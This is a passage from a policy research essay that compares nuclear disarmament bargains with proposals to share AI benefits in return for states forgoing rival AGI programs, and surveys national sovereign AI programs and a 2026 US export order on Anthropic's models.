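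Scholars also disagree about how much Libya gave up. Braut-Hegghammer calls the nuclear effort more a plan than a program, and some of the centrifuges were models that Pakistan had failed to get working. But Qaddafi kept spending heavily until 2003, and Pauly finds that Libyan leaders believed they were only a few years from a weapon. This suggests that Qaddafi valued the equipment. If he had thought it was worthless, the deal would be little evidence of whether benefits can overcome a desire for the bomb.

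Libya's rewards were mostly diplomatic and commercial. The United States had lifted most of its sanctions by April 2005 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. France signed a memorandum in 2007 on supplying a reactor to desalinate seawater, but nobody built it.

### Comparing the four

| State | Civilian nuclear benefits | Other economic benefits | Security terms | Sanctions | Change of threat or regime |
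|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Earlier reactors and training; nothing specific for the bombs | Renewed trade, mainly in return for political reform | No special guarantee | Severe, mainly over apartheid; mostly lifted in 1991 | Cuban withdrawal from Angola; end of apartheid |
| Ukraine | Fuel for existing reactors | Aid for dismantling | Budapest Memorandum | None, but a risk of isolation | New state; growing dispute with Russia |
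| Kazakhstan | Very little | American aid, oil investment, payment for uranium | Similar memorandum; treaty with Russia | None, but a risk of isolation | New state; close ties with Russia |
| Libya | Earlier Soviet reactor; French reactor promised after the deal | Return of trade and oil investment | Private assurances in 2003; British written pledge in 2006 | UN sanctions ended in 2003, most American ones by 2005 | Same ruler; Washington dropped its aim of removing him |

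Libya is the most useful case for judging inducements, because the same man started the program and ended it. In South Africa, a new president who was preparing to hand over power ended the program, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan had never chosen to build the weapons on their soil. Under the earlier rule for starting a program, South Africa's leaders came to value the bomb less as threats declined, while Libya's decision looks more like a response to costs. Qaddafi never suggested that he had stopped seeing a bomb as useful protection, but he had more to gain from giving up the program once he thought he would survive doing so.

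### Cross-national studies of rollback

Rupal Mehta's book *Delaying Doomsday* combines statistics with histories of India, Iran and North Korea. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, it argues that states are most likely to abandon a nuclear weapons program when the United States offers rewards that let leaders save face, backs them with sanctions and keeps the threat of war in the background. Libya fits this argument well, but South Africa doesn't. The reviewer objects that Mehta treats sanctions as either present or absent, and that the threat of attack is one reason governments want nuclear weapons. Libya after 1986 is a good example of the second problem.

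Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, tries to separate the effects of ten policies on states with weapons programs between 1945 and 2012. In about 12 percent of country-years with a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement, the country closed or scaled down an enrichment or reprocessing plant the following year, compared with 5 percent of country-years without one. Foreign aid was not linked to more of these rollbacks, which Petrovics attributes to the difference between lasting cooperation and a one-time payment.

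After controlling for other policies, a cooperation agreement multiplied the odds of rollback by about 1.8, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.8. Being the target in a military dispute multiplied them by 2.8, but it also nearly doubled the odds that the country would expand its plants. Petrovics prefers cooperation because it had no significant link with expansion, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that agreements double the odds of expansion.

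The finding is encouraging for advocates of civilian sharing, but the measure is a poor guide to disarmament. It records no rollback in Ukraine or Kazakhstan, because they gave up warheads rather than enrichment plants. The percentages imply 77 instances of rollback, but the paper's appendix shows only 45 in countries other than the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. At least 32 must therefore come from those five nuclear powers, which may close old plants simply because they have enough bomb material.

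A government that has already begun to lose interest in a bomb, or to improve relations with a supplier, is also more likely to sign an agreement, so the agreement may follow the change rather than cause it. Fuhrmann's opposite finding had a similar problem, and Petrovics uses Fuhrmann's data on agreements. Both results could still be correct, since civilian help can make a weapons program easier to start but harder to continue.

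Mattiacci and Jones, in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (2016), find that states with more nuclear capability are more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to reverse course. A government that could restart its program fairly quickly takes less of a risk by stopping. South Africa, for example, kept under safeguards about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from its bombs, and later turned down President Obama's request to convert it into harmless reactor fuel with American help.

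### What happened to the states that disarmed

In March 2011 the United States, Britain and France began bombing Libya to stop Qaddafi from crushing an uprising. Rebels killed him that October. Britain had promised in a 2006 joint letter not to use force against Libya, and the United States had given informal assurances in 2003. Pauly finds that the nuclear deal hardly came up when Obama and his advisers debated the intervention. A few younger staff members worried that countries such as Iran would conclude they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

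North Korea drew that conclusion publicly. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly's concluding chapter, quotes a state media statement that Washington had "coaxed" Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force". North Korea tested its first bomb five years before Qaddafi fell, so his fall can't explain why it built one. It may help explain why Kim Jong Un has been unwilling to give the weapons up, although a government that wanted to keep them anyway would also find the comparison convenient.

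Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum and took Ukraine's warheads, then broke its promises by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to fight for Ukraine, so they could limit their response to weapons and sanctions without violating the memorandum. Other governments could reasonably conclude that such assurances are worth little when the most likely attacker is a signatory and no other country has agreed to defend the victim.

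It is harder to say whether Ukraine would have been safer if it had kept the warheads. A working arsenal might have deterred Russia, but Ukraine didn't have one in 1994, and Russia might have attacked while Ukraine was trying to take control of the weapons. Western governments would probably also have given Ukraine less help. A leader deciding whether to disarm today may not give those complications much weight.

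Such doubts increase the benefits a government needs before it will accept a deal. Suppose it values the benefits on offer at 20 and its own survival at 200. It should accept only if it thinks disarming adds less than 10 percentage points to its chance of being overthrown. If Libya's fate raises that estimate from 5 points to 15, the benefits would have to be worth more than 30. A supplier could add reactors or aid, but a believable promise not to attack might be much cheaper.

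Such doubts don't make agreement impossible, since Iran accepted the 2015 limits four years after Qaddafi's death. The American withdrawal in 2018 gave Iran a more direct reason for distrust. Even before that, Washington had often struggled to deliver sanctions relief after a state complied. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, notes that sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it dismantled its weapons programs in the 1990s, and that the United States then overthrew Saddam partly because it believed the programs were still active.

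The war that began in February 2026 has probably made it even harder to offer Iran assurances. An interview published by Brown University (2026) a week into the fighting described the war as an apparent attempt at regime change that opened with the killing of Ali Khamenei. With Libya, bargaining over weapons became possible only after Washington stopped trying to remove its ruler.

Neither South Africa nor Kazakhstan has been invaded since disarming. South Africa regained its place in international organizations and helped secure the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995. Kazakhstan shut down its only power reactor in 1999, and in 2025 it chose Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, to lead construction of a nuclear power station.

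## Proposals to share AI benefits in place of rival AGI programs

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would repeat the nuclear offer. One state or coalition would build the most capable systems, and other states would agree not to build rival systems in return for access, a share of the income or a vote on how the systems are used.

The hope behind Atoms for Peace has reappeared in policy advice, stated more plainly than in the 1950s. CNAS (2025) recommended that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning the large stocks of chips a country needs to train its own leading models. Most other proposals are closer to a trade, and a state could accept the deal while still wanting its own program as much as before.

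### What each proposal offers and asks

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) follows Eisenhower's plan most closely. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, and keep chips and dangerous models away from non-members. Poorer members could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them, computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe sees these benefits partly as compensation for the burden of regulation. Members could still build advanced systems if they met the safety rules, so the plan restrains rivals mainly by denying chips to non-members.

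In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to share AI benefits but do not propose a treaty. A leading country could share the resources for building AI (chips, staff, data and training methods), access to finished systems, or money. They think a state might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and accepting these benefits than by entering a risky race, provided it believes the benefits will be delivered. But they also list technological self-determination among the reasons to share, and a country that learns to build its own AI has less need to keep such a bargain.

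Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., December 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. These three elements resemble the main parts of the NPT bargain. Adan and colleagues are mostly concerned with the billions of people who might otherwise miss out on AI, few of whom live in countries that could build AGI.

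Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, proposes a much more specific plan modeled on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran early communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would build AGI together and ban the largest training runs outside the project. Other countries could buy in. A country that stayed out but trained no leading models would be "in good standing". It would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, some equity, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that kept training such models would lose all AI-related trade.

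The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' combined 67 percent is just over two-thirds, so together they could pass any decision without other votes. Another 10 percent of the equity would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get a little under 1 percent if it gave up its own program but did not join, and it could buy more if it joined.

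Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes sharing the benefits of AGI through ordinary share ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and foreigners, including the governments of rival powers, could buy shares. Some shares might carry one vote and others a thousand, with the thousand-vote shares reserved for countries that accept rules on responsible AI. Countries could invest without closing their own AGI programs. Bostrom hopes they would feel less need for such programs, but concedes that the stake on offer is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give them up.

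Other proposals borrow from the NPT. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that copies Article III of the NPT. A state could import large quantities of leading chips only if it complied with an international agency's safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes another plan, NPT+, that combines a limited spread of advanced AI with shared benefits and rules on its use.

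*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the leading AI states as well. The United States and China would head a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that many existing models exceed. Other states could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but under this draft nobody could go on to build the most powerful AI, so a state that joined would have less reason to fear falling behind.

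### Benefits or power

Benefit-sharing gives other states gains from AI that leave relative power roughly unchanged, while power-sharing gives them technology or control that changes it. Money, medical tools and monitored use of a model usually count as benefits. Offensive military technology, a veto over new systems, or a copy of the leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would count as power. The two categories overlap, since a very large payment that nobody could take back would also make the recipient more powerful.

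A state that gave up a major AGI program would probably need a share of power in return. If it accepted only money and monitored access, the leader in AGI could later cut off both and keep sole control of the technology, and by then the state would have lost its own means of catching up. Benefits also can't satisfy a state that was building AGI to keep up with a rival, because by definition they don't narrow the gap between the two.

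Nuclear history suggests an exception for allies. Japan and South Korea both considered building a bomb but relied on American protection instead, even though they had no control over American weapons. They might accept a similar American promise about AI, but China couldn't, because it would want protection from the United States.

By this test, most of the offers are benefits. Forethought would give the founders some real power, since the United States would need the support of several of them for any major decision, but non-members would get little more than access and income. Bostrom's shares carry votes, though a cap might limit any one country to about 20 percent. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions in a joint project and consult its allies. He thinks the project is unlikely to invite adversaries because of the risk of espionage.

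The country with the strongest reason to demand power would therefore get the least of it. In modeling the NPT, Verdier also recommended leaving out states that would take too much to satisfy, but here that would leave the main rival program running. According to Hatz, other researchers have similarly concluded from the Baruch Plan that a rival is unlikely to see an arrangement as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

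### How access could change demand for a national program

Sharing AI should satisfy more of a government's reasons for wanting its own program than sharing reactors did. A reactor can't replace a bomb, but a foreign model can do much of what a national one would do for a country's companies, schools and hospitals. Suppose two governments each value having their own AGI program at 100. Economic value accounts for 60 of that for the first government but only 20 for the second, whose remaining 80 is security and status. If foreign access supplies nine-tenths of the economic value, the value of a national program falls to 46 for the first and 82 for the second. Under the earlier invented figures for weak detection and little dependence, a government builds its own program if it values it above 75, so only the second would.

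Even very generous sharing would leave some wants unmet. Bostrom points out that many people and governments want more than others have, which no absolute amount of wealth can satisfy. A government may also want a model that works well in its own language or reflects its own values. Help with adapting a foreign model might meet that need, but a standard subscription probably wouldn't.

A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on a foreign model would have a lot to lose from a cutoff, which would discourage it from starting its own AI program. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could exploit this dependence by restricting technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. The fuel cutoffs of the 1970s strengthened the case for national enrichment plants. Similar restrictions on AI could make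 a national program more attractive, even as they raised the penalty for starting one.

The concern that sharing technology tempts recipients to start their own weapons programs applies almost unchanged to AGI programs. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, so that a state enters a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Unlike a delivery of reactor fuel, which doesn't help a country enrich more uranium, even access to a finished AI model gives a country some help in developing its own, because developers can train on the model's output and use it in their research.

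Shared resources could also create advocates for rival programs. A national computing center built with foreign chips would employ people who might want to train a national model on them, much as some atomic agencies promoted nuclear explosives. Companies that had built their products on foreign models would have the opposite interest. A civilian program would also provide good cover for military work, since the same training run can serve commercial and military purposes. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could make concealment harder by categorizing the work their customers run.

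A state can also use an AGI program to bargain, as Volpe found with nuclear technology. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI", a rival program named after Europe's joint aircraft maker, among the threats that might persuade the United States to accept an international project. Belfield thinks America's allies could gain leverage in a similar way.

### Subscriptions, chips, weights and trained staff

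A subscription transfers the least capacity because the model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor its use, limit what it does and stop the service at any time. That control also means a subscription does little for a government worried about its security, which would have to expect to lose access in a crisis, when it most needed the model.

A supplier can easily cut off computing time rented on chips it keeps, but it can't readily recover chips it has delivered. Belfield argues that a supplier could still exert pressure by withholding the next generation, since leading chips go out of date within months or years and are hard to stockpile.

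The number of chips also matters. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $300 million at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues. If each chip performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about six years to reach 10²⁷ operations, above which Forethought's draft treaty requires approval. They would pass the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in just over two days. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in three years the same chips could take less than three months to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁷ operations today.

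A country that receives a model's weights gets a finished model without paying to train it, and the supplier can't take the weights back. A government with enough chips could keep using the model in a crisis, though the model would gradually fall behind the leader's newer ones. Belfield suggests sending weights only to licensed operators under international monitoring, and compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched fuel to power stations. An important weakness in the comparison is that a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the theft by looking for missing material, as they can with uranium.

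Trained staff are the hardest benefit to take back and the slowest to become useful. They need chips and data, so training helps a rival program less on its own than when combined with other support. They may also leave, so a training program can end up supplying the leading countries with researchers. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

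| Form of sharing | Capacity for a rival program | Can the supplier take it back? | Value for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Low, though output can help train other models | Yes, at once | Very little |
| Rented computing | Moderate while it lasts | Yes, at once | Very little |
| Delivered chips | High in large numbers | No, but they age quickly | Some |
| Weights | High | No | Considerable until the model falls behind |
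| Trained staff | High after some years, with chips and data | No | Some, in the long run |

The forms of sharing that a supplier can safely offer therefore help a worried government least. O'Keefe recognizes this difficulty and wants benefits that strengthen recipients without letting them keep the chips and weights if they leave the agreement. Subscriptions and rented computing are much better at preventing that than at strengthening recipients.

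### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

AI's civilian and military uses depend largely on the same systems. Bostrom notes that a general model could help with military planning, logistics, drones, weapons research and cyber operations even if nobody designed it for war. This makes civilian access more satisfying, because users get much of the same capability, but it also gives the leader a reason to withhold the best models. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, and doubt that a version without the sensitive abilities would be worth as much. The NPT could promise peaceful technology and forbid bombs because a reactor and a bomb are different objects, whereas an AI treaty would have to separate peaceful from military capabilities within a single product.

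Bostrom argues that if AI made one country's economy grow much faster than a rival's, its military strength would probably grow faster too. The rival might then want its own AGI even if the leader kept all its promises about peaceful use. This weakens the case for offering access to AI as a substitute for a rival program, unless the access is good enough for the rival's economy to keep up.

Remote control favors the supplier because an AI company can monitor access daily and end it in seconds. A subscription therefore suits the continuing compensation in Spaniel's model better than a finished reactor does. But the same control makes the recipient less secure. A power station with fuel in its core keeps running for months after deliveries stop, whereas a remote AI model stops immediately. Some users lost access this way in June 2026, when the US government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw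 its two most advanced models.

AI is also harder than nuclear weapons to contain by controlling materials. Better software does little to change the amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given model needs. Hatz adds that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Belfield, however, found the supply chain for advanced chips more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment, with only one to three companies at many steps. This helps suppliers enforce a deal for some time, but they would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power as algorithms improved.

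Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, which Hatz contrasts with the shared alarm after Hiroshima. A government that doubts AGI is near may accept few benefits in return for not pursuing it, because it thinks it is giving up little. It may also regret the deal and break it if progress turns out to be fast.

### Can the leader be held to its promise?

A leader that promises to share AGI may become too strong for anyone to enforce the promise. Reactor suppliers also broke promises, but their customers could often find another supplier, and some other power could always put pressure on the one that broke its promise. According to research that Hatz reviews, the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If AI gave one state a decisive military and economic lead, that state could stop the payments and ignore the votes with few consequences.

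Suppose a government values its own program at 20, a deal that the leader keeps at 40, and a deal that the leader breaks at 5. It should accept the deal only if it thinks the leader is at least 43 percent likely to keep it. If the government can leave its laboratories and chips idle instead of dismantling them, a broken deal might still be worth 12, and a 29 percent chance is enough. That is a good reason to start with steps that both sides can reverse. But idle laboratories help only if the government notices the breach before the leader is too far ahead, and they make it easier for the government to cheat.

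Forethought's proposal includes several safeguards against an American takeover of the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and all the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If the engineering allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards might deter a seizure, but they would do little once someone had copied the unlocked weights. They would also protect only the founders, since a non-member that had given up its program would have no access to the switches and no part of the weights.

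Bostrom would use property law, treaties and data centers abroad to make expropriation difficult, and he hopes that powerful shareholders in many countries would defend their investments. Courts and investors understand property rights better than they would a new AI organization. But the company would still be subject to its host government, and Bostrom accepts that AGI companies may be more exposed to nationalization than defense companies. He writes that even a rival that trusted the United States to respect its shares might build its own AGI, because the US government could restrict sales of the best systems.

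The timing in Forethought's draft treaty makes the problem worse. The treaty is interim, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes first. A country could therefore give up its program before AGI exists and negotiate its permanent share after the leader has AGI.

Fear of AGI might make agreement easier. Bostrom thinks that if a race clearly carried an extreme risk of catastrophe, even great powers might slow down on their own and rely on the shared project. Scher and colleagues base their proposed halt on the same fear. A halt would require less trust in a leader's generosity but more trust in inspectors, who would have to locate existing chips and check that researchers weren't doing forbidden work. Governments that held back for this reason would want AGI less mainly because they thought it was dangerous, not because of the benefits on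 offer.

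## What states with access to foreign AI models have done, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 most governments have been able to buy access to leading foreign AI models, and many have bought it but still started national AI programs. Such access is part of what a leading AI state would provide if it offered other governments AI benefits in return for giving up their own AGI programs. No leading AI state has yet made a binding offer of this kind.

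CNAS counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). It defines these as government-backed efforts, with substantial public funding, to build up domestic computing, models or data. Governments launched 41 of the projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024.

Access to foreign models didn't remove the wish for national programs, but most of these programs have little to do with AGI. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59 percent of the projects are infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers, 32 percent build or adapt models, and 9 percent assemble data. A government that pays for a model that works well in its language is not running a rival AGI program, just as Denmark was not running a weapons program when it bought a research reactor.

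### Six national programs

Companies in all six countries below could buy leading American models for most of this period, though some products reached Europe late. Their access to chips was less equal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let South Korea, Japan and France buy advanced American chips freely while capping sales to India, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

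| State | Program and start | Public money | What it produced | Main stated motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | National model competition, August 2025 | 200 billion won (about $145 million), plus 1.46 trillion won for chips | Several large models trained from scratch | Matching leading models; less reliance on them |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | About 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) | Subsidized computing; models for Indian languages | Language, industry, control of technology |
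| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models, 2023; Abu Dhabi government cloud, November 2025 | $3.54 billion for the cloud | Open models; a data center run by Oracle | Data control; automating government |
| France | Extension of the Adastra supercomputer, November 2024 | €25 million for the extension | Computing for researchers and companies | "Strategic autonomy" |
| Japan | Fugaku-LLM, May 2023 | Undisclosed | A Japanese-language model | Language; domestic skills |
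| Switzerland | Swiss AI Initiative, December 2023 | About 20 million francs | Apertus, an open model | Openness; domestic control |

The sums are hard to compare. CNAS finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, but its totals mix announcements with money already spent. France's figure is small partly because private investors have funded most of the growth of Mistral, France's leading AI company.

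India has eleven projects in the index, more than any other country. Its government offers researchers and startups more than 38,000 chips at 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls India's strategy a hybrid. The country pays for its own language models and datasets but relies on American companies for most of its chips and much of its cloud computing.

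The Emirates are building their sovereign AI program largely by buying foreign technology. Oracle, an American company, operates Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The Emirates were also the first major foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of what companies sell under the name of sovereignty, reports that Stargate projects abroad mostly host OpenAI's own models on local soil. Such a project is therefore not a sign that the Emirates want to do without American AI.

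Japan's Fugaku-LLM depends less on American technology. According to Lawfare's table of national models, its developers trained it from scratch on the Fugaku supercomputer, which uses processors designed by the Japanese company Fujitsu. But the model has only 13 billion parameters (weights), and a company looking for the most capable model would not choose it.

Although Switzerland's Apertus also performs well below the leading models, the canton of Ticino has adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. The canton couldn't send these documents abroad, so it needed a model it could run itself.

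### Which motives could access satisfy?

Governments usually give several reasons for these programs at once, and foreign access meets some of them better than others.

The need for a model that works in the local language is the easiest to satisfy. Most governments with a model project take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and train it further on local text. Of the 25 projects in the index whose starting model is disclosed, 14 used Meta's Llama. Several governments, including those of Egypt, Thailand and Singapore, have chosen Chinese models instead. Access to open-weight models has probably reduced the number of countries that train their own from scratch, since adapting a foreign model costs far less.

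Suppliers can also do much to help a government control its data. Meinhardt and colleagues describe two French cloud companies, S3NS and Bleu, that run Google's and Microsoft's technology under French management and European law. For secret work, the large American cloud companies sell systems that can run without a connection to their global networks.

Industrial motives are harder to satisfy with access to foreign models. A government that wants its own AI companies, with the jobs and profits they bring, can't get them by subscribing to a foreign one's model. It might accept a share of the foreign company's income, as some of the benefit-sharing designs propose, but nobody has offered that.

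CNAS attributes the growth in models trained from scratch to governments' worry that foreign providers may cut them off. There were 21 such projects by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. That is about a third of the roughly 63 model projects in the index, although CNAS elsewhere gives the share as about 40 percent. By either figure, a minority of governments with model projects have paid extra for a weaker model that foreign providers cannot switch off.

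Sorting programs by motive has a weakness, because governments choose which reasons to announce. A minister asking parliament for money may find foreign threats more persuasive than the interests of a local telecommunications company. Companies encourage such arguments too. Meinhardt and colleagues trace much of the spread of the term "sovereign AI" to Nvidia, whose chief executive told an audience in Paris in 2023 that every country needed its own. They say sales to such programs now bring the company about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. In the nuclear cases, atomic agencies sometimes urged their own governments to build a bomb. With AI, a foreign supplier has helped create demand for national programs, which reactor exporters rarely had reason to do.

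### How close South Korea is to the frontier

South Korea's program comes closest to a frontier effort. The government selected five teams on August 4, 2025, with a budget of 200 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*. It lent chips to three of them. It also planned to buy about 10 billion won of shared data and provide another 20 billion won of broadcast video for training, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The program aims to develop homegrown models "that can rival leading global models", as MLex's *LG AI, SK Telecom, Upstage advance to final round* (2026) puts it.

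The best-documented result is A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom trained on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) in about 73 days, using 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives a total of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is twice the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed in their draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, so South Korea would have had to stop. But Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only at 10²⁷ operations, which is 500 times as many as South Korea used. So whether South Korea has a program that an AGI deal would have to restrain depends on which deal its government is considering.

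On August 18, 2026, the government cut the field to three teams. It will give them 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a team with 1,000 of them would need roughly 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. The government is also buying 13,000 advanced chips for national use. If all of them were that fast and worked on one model, they would take about two and a half years.

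This arithmetic helps explain why officials are reconsidering the program's design. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that at the August announcement they discussed the need for a top-tier independent model, because the leading foreign ones were improving so quickly. The ministry may stop dividing its chips among several teams and use them all for one large model (Money Today, 2026). If it does, South Korea will have moved closer to a frontier program while its companies could still buy the best American models.

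### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

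The law firm considers the order unprecedented. The department had previously advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. It based the order partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every country. On June 26 it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos. Anthropic described them as American organizations that run critical infrastructure. Access to both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

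Allies had particular reason to be annoyed. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption, and the United States refused (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

The episode resembles the nuclear fuel shocks of the 1970s, when the United States changed its terms for friendly customers as well as rivals. It was much shorter and did less damage. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary published a week into the cutoff, predicts a modest economic loss to Europe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable and remained on sale, and open models were only months behind. Europeans had also not yet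 built American models deeply into their public services.

That reassurance has limits, because a customer that switched from Anthropic to another American supplier would still have depended on the US government. Later in June, for example, OpenAI released its next model to a small group of partners first, at the administration's request.

### What leaders said

France reacted most sharply. On June 16, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said, "France must have its own tools" (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). He announced that the civil service would use a tool built on Mistral's models and that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company to replace Palantir, an American software firm. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025, was still in force.

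President Emmanuel Macron took a slightly different position, warning that France wouldn't buy models from American companies if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight. Taken literally, this is a complaint about reliability, which a believable guarantee would answer. A guarantee would do less to address Lecornu's statement, because a country that must have its own tools can't be satisfied with better terms for using another country's.

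Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed how relying too heavily on certain models leaves countries vulnerable. At the G7 summit that week, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, instead called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Britain also sought access by requesting an exemption. Governments therefore drew at least two lessons from the ban, and some wanted a more dependable supply of American models more than they wanted to replace them.

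Politicians had their own reasons to speak strongly, so their budgets are better evidence than their speeches. France was heading into a presidential election, and candidates from the center, the right and the far left all used the episode. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes British and Finnish politicians giving similar warnings.

### What followed by December

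Several policies that look like responses to the order began before it. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days earlier. The package aims to triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years and sets a target of about €422 billion in total investment over a decade, though the Commission hasn't settled who will pay. Canada announced an AI strategy on June 4, with $2.3 billion for sovereign AI and plans for a national supercomputer by 2031 (Stan 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*).

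| Step | Date in 2026 | Relation to earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| European sovereignty package | June 3 | Came before the order |
| Canadian AI strategy | June 4 | Came before the order |
| French civil service tool using Mistral | June 16 | Probably in preparation already |
| South Korea considers a single large model | August 18 | Change to a 2025 program |
| Canadian stake in Cohere | October 29 | Much larger than earlier support |
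| Paris Call for AI safety and security | November 9 | New declaration, joined by American companies |

Canada's investment in Cohere, a Toronto AI company, is the most likely case of a real effect. The government had promised the company C$240 million in December 2024. On October 29, 2026, it committed up to C$1.6 billion in return for shares. Under the terms in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing there by 2030. Prime Minister Carney called the deal an investment "in choice, in security", concerns that the June cutoff had made more pressing.

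But Canada was also in a trade war with the United States, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* lists alongside the cutoff as a source of the new policy. The article also describes an older complaint that American companies had bought up Canadian AI research and hired away the people who did it. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, said the country does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border", meaning the largest American cloud companies. Given these worries, Canada might have bought the stake, or perhaps a smaller one, even without the June order.

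Cohere concentrates on models for businesses and governments, according to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026), so it isn't a rival AGI program. Nvidia is one of the private investors that joined the deal.

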